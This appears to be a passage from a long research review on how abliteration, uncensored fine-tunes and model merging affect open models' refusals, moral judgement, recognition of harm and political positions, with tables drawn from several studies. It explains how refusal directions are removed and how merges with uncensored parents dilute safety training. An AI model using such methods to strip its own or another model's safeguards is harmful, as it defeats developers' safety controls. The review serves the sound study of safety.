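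Fafuła answers the possible objection that an uncensored model just speaks more freely. He argues that speaking more freely should raise confidence in both model families, but Gemma's fell. This argument is weaker than it looks because the fall was less than a hundredth of the scale. His better argument is that the original models were not holding anything back on this task, so uncensoring them could not make them speak more freely.

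A more serious limitation is that Fafuła did not compare the abliterated models with copies edited by the same amount in a random direction. Some of the shift could therefore come simply from changing the weights, although a random change would probably not make both families more optimistic. The study also covers only one maker of edited models, whose exact method is not public, and tests one task in one language, with the model playing one role. Fafuła notes that the optimism may be part of a more general positivity unrelated to finance.

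Even with these limits, the result suggests that removing refusals also changes other behaviour. The shift falls far short of a change of character, though. Like the originals, the edited models gave the same call on more than nine repeats in ten, and most of their calls would have matched the originals'. Google and Alibaba are also unlikely to have set out to instil optimism about Polish shares, so the study shows that dispositions can shift, but not that a developer's values were lost.

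### Recognising harm and complying anyway

An edited model that helps with a harmful request may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and help anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and one Qwen.

A chat model reads a user's request and then a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends. The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of each part. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept it, while at the end of the fixed tokens they grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. Llama 3 refused 96.0 per cent of harmful requests with the fixed tokens and 58.9 per cent without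 them, which suggests that much of the decision to refuse forms as the model reads those tokens.

Each grouping gives a direction, found the same way as the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1, so deleting the refusal direction would leave the harmfulness direction almost intact.

Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and geometry alone does not show that the two do different jobs. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested them with a question to which recognising harm and refusing would give opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed Qwen's answers from "No" to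 "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, weakening the harmfulness direction produced "No", but weakening the refusal direction did not. A model that has lost its refusal signal can therefore still label a request harmful and carry it out.

A later replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), supports this only in part. Strengthening the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of a larger Qwen model's judgements. In Llama 3.1, it reversed 23 per cent in an initial test but none in a stricter one that matched the strength of the intervention and compared its effect with that of random directions.

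Fine-tuning had a similar effect to weakening the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, while their internal signal of harm stayed almost the same. Because this signal still flags requests that the model no longer refuses, the researchers propose using it as a built-in filter. But they also report that the internal signal of refusal changed little in models that had largely stopped refusing. A signal can evidently persist inside a model without controlling what it does, so a surviving signal is not always evidence of a surviving value.

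### Where moral judgement comes from, and whether it survives

Recognising harm is only a small part of moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson traced a broader set of patterns that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text in OLMo 3, whose developer, Ai2, publishes copies saved at many points in training. The patterns were already close to their final form after 1,000 steps of pretraining (a cosine of 0.87) and had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and the later stages of post-training did not change them further. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so post-training had created most of it.

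Reblitz-Richardson's results from removing refusals fit this. OLMo's refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25 per cent to zero, while its score for moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). But OLMo rarely refused in the first place, so the edit had little to remove. In Llama 3.1, which refuses far more, accuracy in moral judgement fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Deleting random directions left it at about 0.75, so in this case removing refusal did cause the loss. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that OLMo's refusals respond to a narrow signal of harm, whereas Llama's draw on broad moral content, so removing them also damages some of that content.

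Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, ran standard tests on four small models before and after abliteration. In one test, from the ETHICS benchmark, the models judged whether everyday actions were wrong, and guessing would score about 50. The other tests came from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about recognising harm.

| Test (per cent correct, before and after) | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B (built on Llama) | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
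|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | 60.2, 59.4 | 56.8, 56.2 | 73.7, 71.8 | 73.7, 53.7 |
| Ethics and morality (SafetyBench) | 82.0, 80.9 | 69.9, 67.7 | 84.4, 81.1 | 85.4, 77.4 |
| Illegal activities (SafetyBench) | 86.0, 83.8 | 77.8, 77.4 | 88.6, 81.3 | 89.8, 82.1 |
| Unfair bias (SafetyBench) | 69.2, 68.5 | 68.1, 67.7 | 63.9, 66.2 | 68.0, 67.5 |

Qwen lost 20 points on everyday moral judgement and ended up near chance. It almost always said "no" when asked whether something was wrong, yet it could still pick out harmful situations from a list of options. Most of its moral knowledge seems to have survived, but the way it answered direct questions changed. Some of the loss may be general damage, since Qwen also dropped 9.2 points on a short arithmetic test.

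Reblitz-Richardson found that removing refusals harmed Llama 3.1's moral judgement but not Qwen2.5's, whereas Chacón Menke and Phan found the reverse. Llama started only ten points above chance on ETHICS, so its score there had little room to fall. The researchers also edited the models separately and asked them different questions. The effect of abliteration on moral judgement therefore probably depends on the edit and the form of the question as well as the model, and neither study supports a general rule.

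Scores for unfair bias changed by at most 2.3 points, and Gemma's went up. These questions test whether a model recognises bias. A model could answer them correctly and still treat people unequally in other responses, so they reveal little about any fairness its developer trained in.

There is even less evidence on honesty. TruthfulQA scores fall after abliteration, but this may reflect lost caution as much as lost honesty. The closest thing to a paired test of honesty is *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026). After the refusal direction was removed, six models largely stopped distinguishing their own words from words the researchers had inserted into their responses, although they retained their general knowledge.

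An edit can also target moral judgement directly. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), deleting a direction for moral value from a model's activations did not reliably disrupt its moral ratings. It took reversing the direction to move the ratings away from human ones. Moral judgement therefore looks harder to delete than refusal. The study also found that some models conflate different kinds of good, such as moral, grammatical and economic good. If refusal overlaps with a shared sense of "good" in those models, removing refusal could disturb judgements unrelated to harm. That might explain how an edit to refusals affects stock picks, though nobody has tested the link.

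### Political positions

Some people choose uncensored models to escape political censorship, especially in models from China, where regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested whether abliteration removes this censorship. Ko is a computer scientist and a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he has a stake in the subject. He compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an American model, with an abliterated version of each.

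The models judged pairs of statements about Taiwan's sovereignty and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. One statement in each pair matched the constitutional position of Taiwan's government or the documented record of 1989, and the other matched Beijing's position. The score is the model's probability of answering yes to the first kind of statement minus its probability of answering yes to the second. It ranges from −1, for a model that always gives Beijing's position, to +1. Ko presented every statement in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

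| Score, before and after abliteration | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt on sovereignty | +0.58, +0.61 | +0.05, +0.11 | +0.57, +0.62 |
| Bolt on 1989 | +0.34, +0.43 | +0.20, +0.30 | +0.43, +0.49 |
| Qwen on sovereignty | −0.07, +0.20 | −0.36, −0.15 | −0.15, +0.20 |
| Qwen on 1989 | +0.09, +0.52 | −0.01, +0.42 | +0.06, +0.67 |

Qwen's answers changed most on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. When asked open questions about it, the original model refused 23 times out of 27, and the abliterated version never refused. On yes-or-no questions, the original was about as likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians as to affirm that it did not, while the abliterated version clearly favoured the true statement. The original's tendency to refuse had apparently obscured what it had learned, even in these short answers.

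The edited Qwen kept much of Beijing's position on sovereignty. It still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. Of its 243 open answers, 115 included the phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant, down from 166. The model also used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attribution, whereas Bolt attributed them to the Chinese government.

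Bolt's views hardly changed, but it mainly became more likely to say yes. In Traditional characters, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, while the probability that it called Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A tester who asked only one of these questions would have reported a political shift towards whichever view the question proposed. This tendency to agree resembles the optimism in Fafuła's experiment, and Qwen2.5's reluctance to call anything wrong may be related. Abliteration may often make a model's answers more agreeable or permissive, but it doesn't always, since the edited Qwen in Ko's study agreed less with Beijing's statements.

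A trained response can let a model avoid a question without depending on the refusal direction, and abliteration left one such response in Bolt. When Ko asked both versions of Bolt in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, they usually replied with a single sentence saying that NVIDIA's researchers had trained them. Because the sentence names NVIDIA, Ko thinks it most likely comes from the company's post-training.

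A model may also hold positions that its developer did not choose. The original Bolt's probability of affirming that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones, although the two sentences differ only in script. Statements about other countries showed no such gap. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Ko found that text about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in Traditional characters. If Bolt learned the difference from text like this, an open model also spreads political positions that its developer may never have chosen, and abliteration does not remove those either.

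Two pairs of models are a small sample, and all four models were heavily compressed. The edited Qwen also stores some of the altered weights at higher precision than the original does, which could account for part of its shift. The score measures agreement with the position of Taiwan's government, so a high value does not indicate neutrality.

The evidence on American partisan leanings is indirect. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) pushed a model's activations in partisan directions. The pretrained version wrote text with a matching slant, but the assistant-trained version's text did not shift in the same way. The study concludes that post-training teaches a neutral manner and leaves the underlying partisan structure intact. It did not remove refusals, so it is still unknown whether an abliterated model would keep its neutral manner.

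### Whether a value that does not govern action is a value

A critic could accept all this and still deny that a developer's values survive, arguing that a value has to govern action. On this view, a model that detects that a request is harmful and helps anyway no longer holds the value, because detecting the harm doesn't affect what the model does.

For harmful requests, the critic has a strong case. Developers train refusals so that a model will not help, and if it helps anyway, the victim gains nothing from the fact that the model internally represented the request as harmful. OLMo's moral patterns also formed in pretraining, before Ai2 had taught it to refuse anything, and an ability to tell right from wrong learned from text looks more like knowledge than commitment. An anthropologist can describe a society's taboos without feeling bound by them. High scores on a moral test therefore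 largely reflect capability, and their survival after abliteration is poor evidence that the developer's values survived.

The critic goes too far in treating compliance as the only action that matters. Chacón Menke and Phan gave their abliterated models 90 harmful requests, then asked each model to criticise and rewrite its answers. The two models built on Llama produced much less harmful material the second time, and the DeepSeek version produced none in several categories. In these models, recognising harm could again change the output when the model was asked to criticise its answer. Part of the restraint came from the researchers' instructions to recommend a refusal where necessary. Gemma and Qwen often failed to notice the harm despite the same instructions, and some critiques suggested improvements to harmful answers. A judgement of harm that survives abliteration can therefore still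 affect what some models do under some conditions, though less than the developer intended.

Refusals also don't always reflect the value behind them. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refused a harmless request, it had usually represented the request internally as harmless, so something else, perhaps the wording, had triggered the refusal. Removing a refusal like this, such as the refusal to translate a ruling for the Swiss court, takes away a habit that served no value. Refusals still count as values under the definition used here, but declining a request is a different disposition from recognising harm, and the evidence shows that someone can remove a model's refusals and largely keep its recognition of harm.

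The critic's argument does not apply to political positions, because a model acts on such a position when it answers, for example, that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China.

### Which values can be separated

Refusals are the only kind of value that several independent teams have separated from capability in many models. In practice, models that lose their refusals also mostly lose their restraint about harm, though they still tend to recognise harm. Judging by Ko's two pairs, political positions and trained evasions can largely survive abliteration. Moral judgement survives in some tests and gets worse in others, and the evidence on honesty and fairness is too limited to draw a conclusion. None of the paired tests found a change in a model's whole character.

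A trait that survives abliteration may still be easy to remove by other means. When Ko gave the edited Qwen a standing instruction of four sentences stating the position of Taiwan's government, the model's sovereignty scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97. The instruction supplied the answers to the test, so the result shows only how readily the model follows its context. An instruction also doesn't change the weights, so derivatives would not inherit the new position. Fine-tuning could make the change permanent, given how strongly it sets a model's stances in the first place.

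Changing another trait can also leave a model's refusals largely intact. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that making models flatter users less did not consistently make them refuse harmful requests more often, and that making them flatter users more hardly changed their refusals.

Abliteration often removes a model's refusals while preserving its capabilities, but it removes political positions much less often, so an uncensored Qwen still gives Beijing's view of Taiwan. The results for uncensored fine-tunes could be quite different, because fine-tuning can also add new opinions. Almost all of the paired tests so far compare original models with abliterated ones, so they provide little evidence of how much further fine-tunes depart from their developers' values.

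## Merging models and what happens to their values

A person who wants a model that excels at mathematics and never refuses can make one without training it. If a mathematics fine-tune and an uncensored version of the same parent model have both been published, open-source software can merge the two into a new model. Merges are rare, but they can spread a change in values whether or not they also pass on the skills people want.

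### Task vectors

Fine-tuning moves each of a model's weights a little way from its value in the parent. Write θ_parent for the full list of the parent's weights and θ_k for the weights of fine-tune k. The difference between them,

τ_k = θ_k − θ_parent,

is the fine-tune's task vector. It has as many entries as the model has weights, and it records everything that the fine-tuning changed, including changes its maker never intended. Task arithmetic, one of the merging methods described in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, multiplies each task vector by a chosen factor λ_k and adds the results to the parent:

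θ = θ_parent + Σ λ_k τ_k.

Suppose that two numbers could sum up a model, its skill at mathematics and its tendency to refuse, and that the parent scores (1, 1). A mathematics fine-tune adds (0.8, −0.1), because training on new material often weakens refusals slightly. An uncensored fine-tune adds (0.1, −1.0). Half of each task vector gives

(1, 1) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.1) + 0.5 × (0.1, −1.0) = (1.45, 0.45).

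| Model | Mathematics | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics fine-tune | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Uncensored fine-tune | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| Merge, half of each task vector | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Merge, all of each task vector | 1.90 | −0.10 |
| Merge, all of the mathematics vector minus half of the uncensored one | 1.75 | 1.40 |

The half-and-half merge has 81 per cent of the specialist's skill and 45 per cent of the parent's refusals. At full strength, the merge is slightly better at mathematics than the specialist and never refuses, since a refusal score below zero counts as zero. In the last row, subtracting the uncensored vector makes the model refuse more than its parent, so the same arithmetic can remove refusals or add them.

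Merging two models is more likely to average something like their log-odds of refusing than the share of requests they refuse. Suppose one parent has log-odds of +4 and refuses 98 per cent of the time, while the other has log-odds of −2 and refuses 12 per cent of the time. The average is +1, so an equal merge refuses 73 per cent of the time, well above the midpoint of 55. With parents at +2 and −4, the merge refuses only 27 per cent of the time, well below the midpoint of 45. An equal merge can therefore keep most of the refusals or lose most of them, depending on how strongly each parent tended to refuse or comply.

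Adding a task vector scaled by a large factor breaks the model. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, scaled up the task vector from a pretrained model to its developer's finished assistant. With a factor of 1.1, the model still followed 75.4 per cent of precise instructions and solved 55.1 per cent of hard competition problems. With a factor of 2, these figures fell to 10.3 and 0.6 per cent.

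### How the main methods differ

Simple averaging takes a weighted mean of two models' parameters, λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. For two fine-tunes of the same parent, this is the same as task arithmetic with scaling factors that sum to 1, so the half-and-half merge above is also a plain average.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, treats each model's weights as an arrow and follows the arc between the two tips instead of the straight line. If Ω is the angle between the arrows, the model a fraction t of the way along the arc is

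[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂.

Averaging two models' weights gives a vector shorter than its parents, because the straight line between them cuts inside the arc. SLERP avoids this by following the arc. The difference hardly matters for closely related models. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tunes of a small Gemma model. In every layer, the cosine with the parent's weights was above 0.99987. At that angle the average is only about 0.003 per cent too short, and SLERP gave almost exactly the same results as averaging.

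TIES deals with changes that cancel each other. Suppose three fine-tunes move the same weight by +0.6, −0.5 and +0.02. Their average is only +0.04 because the two large changes nearly cancel. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector (here the +0.02), adds up the rest to find the dominant sign, and averages only the changes with that sign. The merge then moves the weight by +0.6.

DARE reduces the number of collisions instead. It deletes a random share p of the entries in each task vector and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The expected total change stays the same, but two task vectors now overlap on only about one weight in a hundred. People often apply DARE first and then TIES.

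None of these rules depends on what a weight does. If a mathematics fine-tune and a safety fine-tune change the same weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change.

### Why merging needs a common ancestor

Averaging works mainly between models that descend from the same pretrained model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute this partly to the arbitrary order of a network's internal units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A network with L such layers of n units therefore has (n!)^L equivalent versions, or 36 for two layers of three units.

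Two models trained from separate random starts will almost certainly have their units in different orders. If the fifth unit of a layer responds to French in one model and to negative numbers in the other, averaging the models produces a unit that does neither job well. Fine-tunes of the same model keep its order, so the fifth unit does much the same job in all of them.

Distance matters as well. Training lowers a model's loss, which is a measure of its errors. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how much loss an equal average can add:

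loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ (K / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where K is the sharpest rate at which the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. Fine-tunes of one parent usually stay close to it and therefore to each other, whereas separately trained models can be very far apart.

The bound is less reassuring about values because it compares the merged model with the average of its parents. If one parent refuses harmful requests and the other complies, that average is already unsafe, and a merged model that complies half the time would easily satisfy the bound.

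Because merging requires models with a common ancestor, nobody can remove Qwen's refusals by averaging it with an uncensored Llama. Somebody has to uncensor a Qwen model first. Since that costs very little, the requirement probably slows the spread of uncensoring less than it slows the spread of skills that are expensive to train. Behavior can also spread between model families in other ways, such as through training text, which is how ChatGPT's refusals reached other developers' models.

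Separately trained networks can sometimes be merged. Some algorithms match up their units before averaging them. "Frankenmerging" stacks whole layers from different models instead of averaging them, but getting a good result takes much more trial and error. Merging across versions of one model family is easier. Hu and colleagues' ParamΔ method adds the task vector of a developer's entire post-training to a newer version of the pretrained model. This can give the newer model the developer's refusals and manner without putting it through that training.

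### How merging dilutes safety training

The best-known early warning came in 2024 from Hammoud and co-authors, in a paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. According to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 paper's main result was that one misaligned parent can dominate a merged model's behaviour, making it more toxic and easier to jailbreak while barely changing its scores on ordinary tasks.

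Roy and colleagues found a milder form of this when they merged an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, a version with extra safety training, and specialist fine-tunes that were better at reasoning but produced toxic output more often.

| Llama 3 8B | Toxic outputs (%) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8 | 79.1 |
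| Specialist 2 | 24.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 78.4 |
| TIES merge | 17.6 | 78.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 79.6 |

If all four parents contributed equally to the plain average, proportional blending would give a toxicity rate of 18.6 per cent and a reasoning score of 75.5. The actual merge was more toxic and better at reasoning. It kept more of the specialists' skill and less of the safety training than a proportional blend would have, as one would expect if capability survives merging better than values do.

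Hu and colleagues found a sharper contrast by merging a developer's assistant with the pretrained model it came from. The table gives their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. ToxiGen tests a model on hateful statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

| Share of the assistant in the merge | ToxiGen | WMDP | Following instructions | Competition mathematics |
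|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0% (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 |

Replacing a tenth of the assistant with the pretrained model removed about 65 per cent of the ToxiGen gain from post-training, but only about 2 per cent of the gains in instruction-following and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5, replacing a tenth was enough to erase the whole ToxiGen gain. Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly the same in both families, as it did when Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 3.

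Part of the drop in ToxiGen scores may reflect a lost ability to answer this kind of question rather than a change in what the model will write. The pretrained Gemma and its three nearest merges all score exactly 43.2, as they would if they gave the same answer to nearly every item. ToxiGen also began as a dataset for detecting hate speech and doesn't measure refusals directly.

People who make such merges may not be trying to uncensor a model. Hu and colleagues wanted to reduce the overconfidence that post-training causes. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40 per cent before post-training to over 90 per cent after it, without a matching gain in accuracy. The half-and-half merge was better calibrated than the assistant (its confidence matched its accuracy more closely), and it scored 44.1 per cent on a difficult knowledge test,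 up from 39.8. Somebody who chose the merge for these reasons would have lost the safety gain unintentionally.

Hu and colleagues argue that such merges add no new risk, because the pretrained model is already public and a merge is at least as safe. Their figures don't quite support this, since most of the Qwen merges score below the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. More importantly, a model with weakened safety training is more useful to someone with bad intentions if it also follows instructions well. The pretrained Gemma follows only 19 per cent of precise instructions, while the merge that is nine-tenths assistant model follows 76 per cent.

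### When refusals survive a merge

Merging doesn't always undo safety training. Choudhary and colleagues trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to grade medical requests for harm on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two, weighting them equally.

| Model | Correct grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
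| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading fine-tune | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE and TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The grading fine-tune had almost stopped refusing jailbreaks, but its merges with the refusal fine-tune refused nearly as many as the refusal fine-tune did. In this case, the merges lost the grading skill rather than the refusals.

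The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they weren't cancelling each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. The refusal fine-tune had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading one on about 9,000. Even when both vectors are halved, the longer one can outweigh the shorter, and TIES is designed to favour large changes.

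When the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, the plain average refused 58.8 per cent of jailbreaks but still graded only 10.5 per cent of requests correctly. With the combination of DARE and TIES, the balance between the two skills reversed, and the merged model refused 29.2 per cent of jailbreaks and graded 20.0 per cent of requests correctly. Size therefore matters, but the smaller training set also produced a model that was weaker at refusing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

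Choudhary and colleagues conclude that merging turned a graded recognition of harm into broad refusal, but the scores are weaker evidence of lost recognition than they appear. Guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so a model that scores 0.6 per cent is probably not giving a grade. The merged model may have stopped answering in that form while still representing some requests as more harmful than others, as abliterated models often do.

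If a change's survival in a merge depends largely on its size, it depends less on whether the change made the model safer or less safe. A heavily trained uncensored model could override a lightly trained specialist, and a light edit could disappear if the other model was heavily trained. Choudhary and colleagues didn't merge an abliterated model, so their results don't show how well abliteration survives.

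### Merging to restore or protect values

Fine-tuning on harmless material can accidentally weaken refusals, and some researchers use merging to restore them. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the fine-tuned model with the model it came from. This method needs no safety data, which developers rarely publish. In the toy example, averaging the mathematics fine-tune with its parent gives (1.4, 0.95), which restores half of the lost refusals but loses half of the new skill.

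In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of repair alongside their own, more selective method. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new skill, followed by the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Version | Llama 3.1, school arithmetic | Qwen 2.5, school arithmetic | Llama 2, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8, 11.3 | 54.6, 14.2 | 55.2, 5.0 |
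| Fine-tuned | 78.2, 28.3 | 77.0, 22.1 | 72.6, 12.5 |
| Merged with the original | 77.1, 13.5 | 65.7, 17.7 | 64.5, 8.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5, 8.8 | 78.4, 10.1 | 72.2, 8.1 |

For Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2, merging with the original roughly matched the toy example, recovering between 55 and 60 per cent of the lost safety but losing about half of the new skill. Llama 3.1 did much better, recovering 87 per cent of the safety and losing only about a quarter of the skill.

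SafeMERGE changes only some layers to try to avoid this trade-off. For each layer, it treats the difference in weights between the developer's assistant and the pretrained model as the direction of safety training, then measures the cosine similarity between that direction and the fine-tuning update. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, it blends the layer with the same layer from a copy fine-tuned on safe answers. When the researchers selected layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, Llama 3.1's arithmetic score fell sharply to 42.1 per cent.

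In two of the three columns, the repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the developer's original, so SafeMERGE did more than restore what fine-tuning had removed. The copy fine-tuned on safe answers had learned from a public safety dataset, and some of the repaired model's refusals must come from that dataset rather than from Meta or Alibaba. A merge can therefore make a model safe again without restoring its developer's values.

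Merging can also combine values that the parent models acquired separately. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used preference optimisation to train copies of one model for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a pair of these. They then merged the copies using 12 existing methods and one of their own. For comparison, they trained single models on mixtures of all the data. They measured overall performance as the average percentage gain across the three values.

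Every merge of Llama 3 improved on the original. Existing merging methods produced gains of between 0.5 and 13.0 per cent, and the new method produced a gain of 15.0 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the best data mixture. On Mistral, existing methods ranged from a loss of 0.3 per cent to a gain of 2.5 per cent, and the new method produced a gain of 3.4 per cent. Merging models that have all had safety training therefore seems to preserve their values fairly well, but the large improvements occurred only with Llama 3.

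Yang and colleagues measure harmlessness by averaging two tests. One checks whether a model's answers are safe, and the other, OR-Bench, checks whether it avoids refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. In their best Llama merge, the OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. The gain in "harmlessness" therefore came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. This is an improvement for users, but it doesn't show that merging made the model more cautious about harm.

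AlignMerge, the method that Roy and colleagues propose, protects values during the merge itself. It uses Fisher information, which measures how much a model's output changes when its weights move in a given direction. In a small example of theirs, one direction has a sensitivity of 9 and another a sensitivity of 1, so the cost of a move (Δ₁, Δ₂) is

9Δ₁² + Δ₂².

AlignMerge finds the directions in which changes to a model's weights most affect its answers about safety, and penalizes movement along them. The merged model can still gain skills through changes in other directions. For example, a step of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09 in a sensitive direction but 0.01 in another. AlignMerge adds a further penalty if an alignment score falls below a chosen floor.

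On Llama 3, AlignMerge reduced the rate of toxic outputs to 8.3 per cent and kept the reasoning score within a point of the better specialist. Without the penalty on sensitive directions, the toxicity rate was 14.7 per cent. Results averaged over four other model families were similar, with a toxicity rate of 8.9 per cent for AlignMerge and 23.4 per cent for naive merging.

The floor may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. The alignment score measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of signal can remain almost unchanged in models that have begun to comply with harmful requests. The fall in toxicity is better evidence, because it is measured from what the models wrote. The exact ranking of SafeMERGE, AlignMerge and Yang's method means little, because each performs best in the paper that introduces it.

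### When benchmark scores choose the merge

Choosing the factors by hand takes guesswork, so Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI automated it. The method in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* starts from a combination of DARE and TIES and lets the settings differ from layer to layer. An algorithm called CMA-ES generates a batch of random settings around its current best guess, tests the resulting models, moves the guess towards the settings that scored well, and repeats.

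The researchers also searched for new ways to route text through the parents' layers. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes, counting the option to skip a step. They made the search manageable by keeping the layers in order, repeating the whole sequence a few times, and letting the algorithm switch each layer on or off. Because this method doesn't average any weights, it can in principle combine models with no common ancestor.

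The team used the searches to combine a model's knowledge of Japanese with skill at mathematics, and obtained a Japanese model with 7 billion parameters that beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion. The team guided this kind of search by accuracy on mathematics problems, which does not measure refusals or any other value.

In the toy example, let a and b be the factors on the mathematics and uncensored vectors, each between 0 and 1. The merge scores 1 + 0.8a + 0.1b for mathematics and 1 − 0.1a − b for refusal. A search that maximizes only the mathematics score sets both factors to 1, because even the uncensored model adds a little skill. Setting b to 1 instead of 0 raises the mathematics score from 1.8 to 1.9 but eliminates every refusal.

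Either of two small changes to the rules reverses the result. If the factors have to sum to 1, the mathematics score is 1.1 + 0.7a, which is highest when the merge uses only the mathematics model, and nine-tenths of the refusals remain. If the factors can vary freely but the score also includes refusal, multiplied by a weight w, then each unit increase in b changes the total by 0.1 − w, so the best merge excludes the uncensored model whenever w is above 0.1.

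A search guided only by benchmarks doesn't necessarily remove a developer's values, because the merged model inherits values from whichever parent contributes the measured skill. If an uncensored model has lost some of its arithmetic, as Yi did in Young's tests, the search will tend to leave it out and the refusals may remain. If a benchmark contains questions that cautious models refuse, each refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the search favours parents that refuse less. This effect should be close to zero for school arithmetic and larger for medicine or for criminal law, the field in which the Swiss court's Llama refused legitimate tasks.

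Hobbyists have applied much the same rule by hand. In early 2024, merges held most of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their benchmark scores. The leaderboard's second version tested models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. Anyone who merged the highest-ranked models to try to score higher was selecting for those skills, and nobody had to check what values the new model got from its parents.

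## How traits pass from parent models to derivatives

Most derivatives have only one parent, so how far a developer's values spread depends mainly on how faithfully fine-tuning and compression pass them on. Evolution by natural selection likewise requires offspring to resemble their parents. Even a popular parent would leave no trace of its values in later generations if its derivatives were no more like it than like any other model, whereas perfect copies would spread the developer's values as far as the models themselves.

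### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues measured this resemblance in their collection of 1.86 million models. They treated each model's metadata, which records its licence, languages, task and tags, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They turned the metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term, and gave rare terms more weight. The cosine between two lists measured how similar the models were. They then compared relatives from the same fine-tuning trees with random pairs of models.

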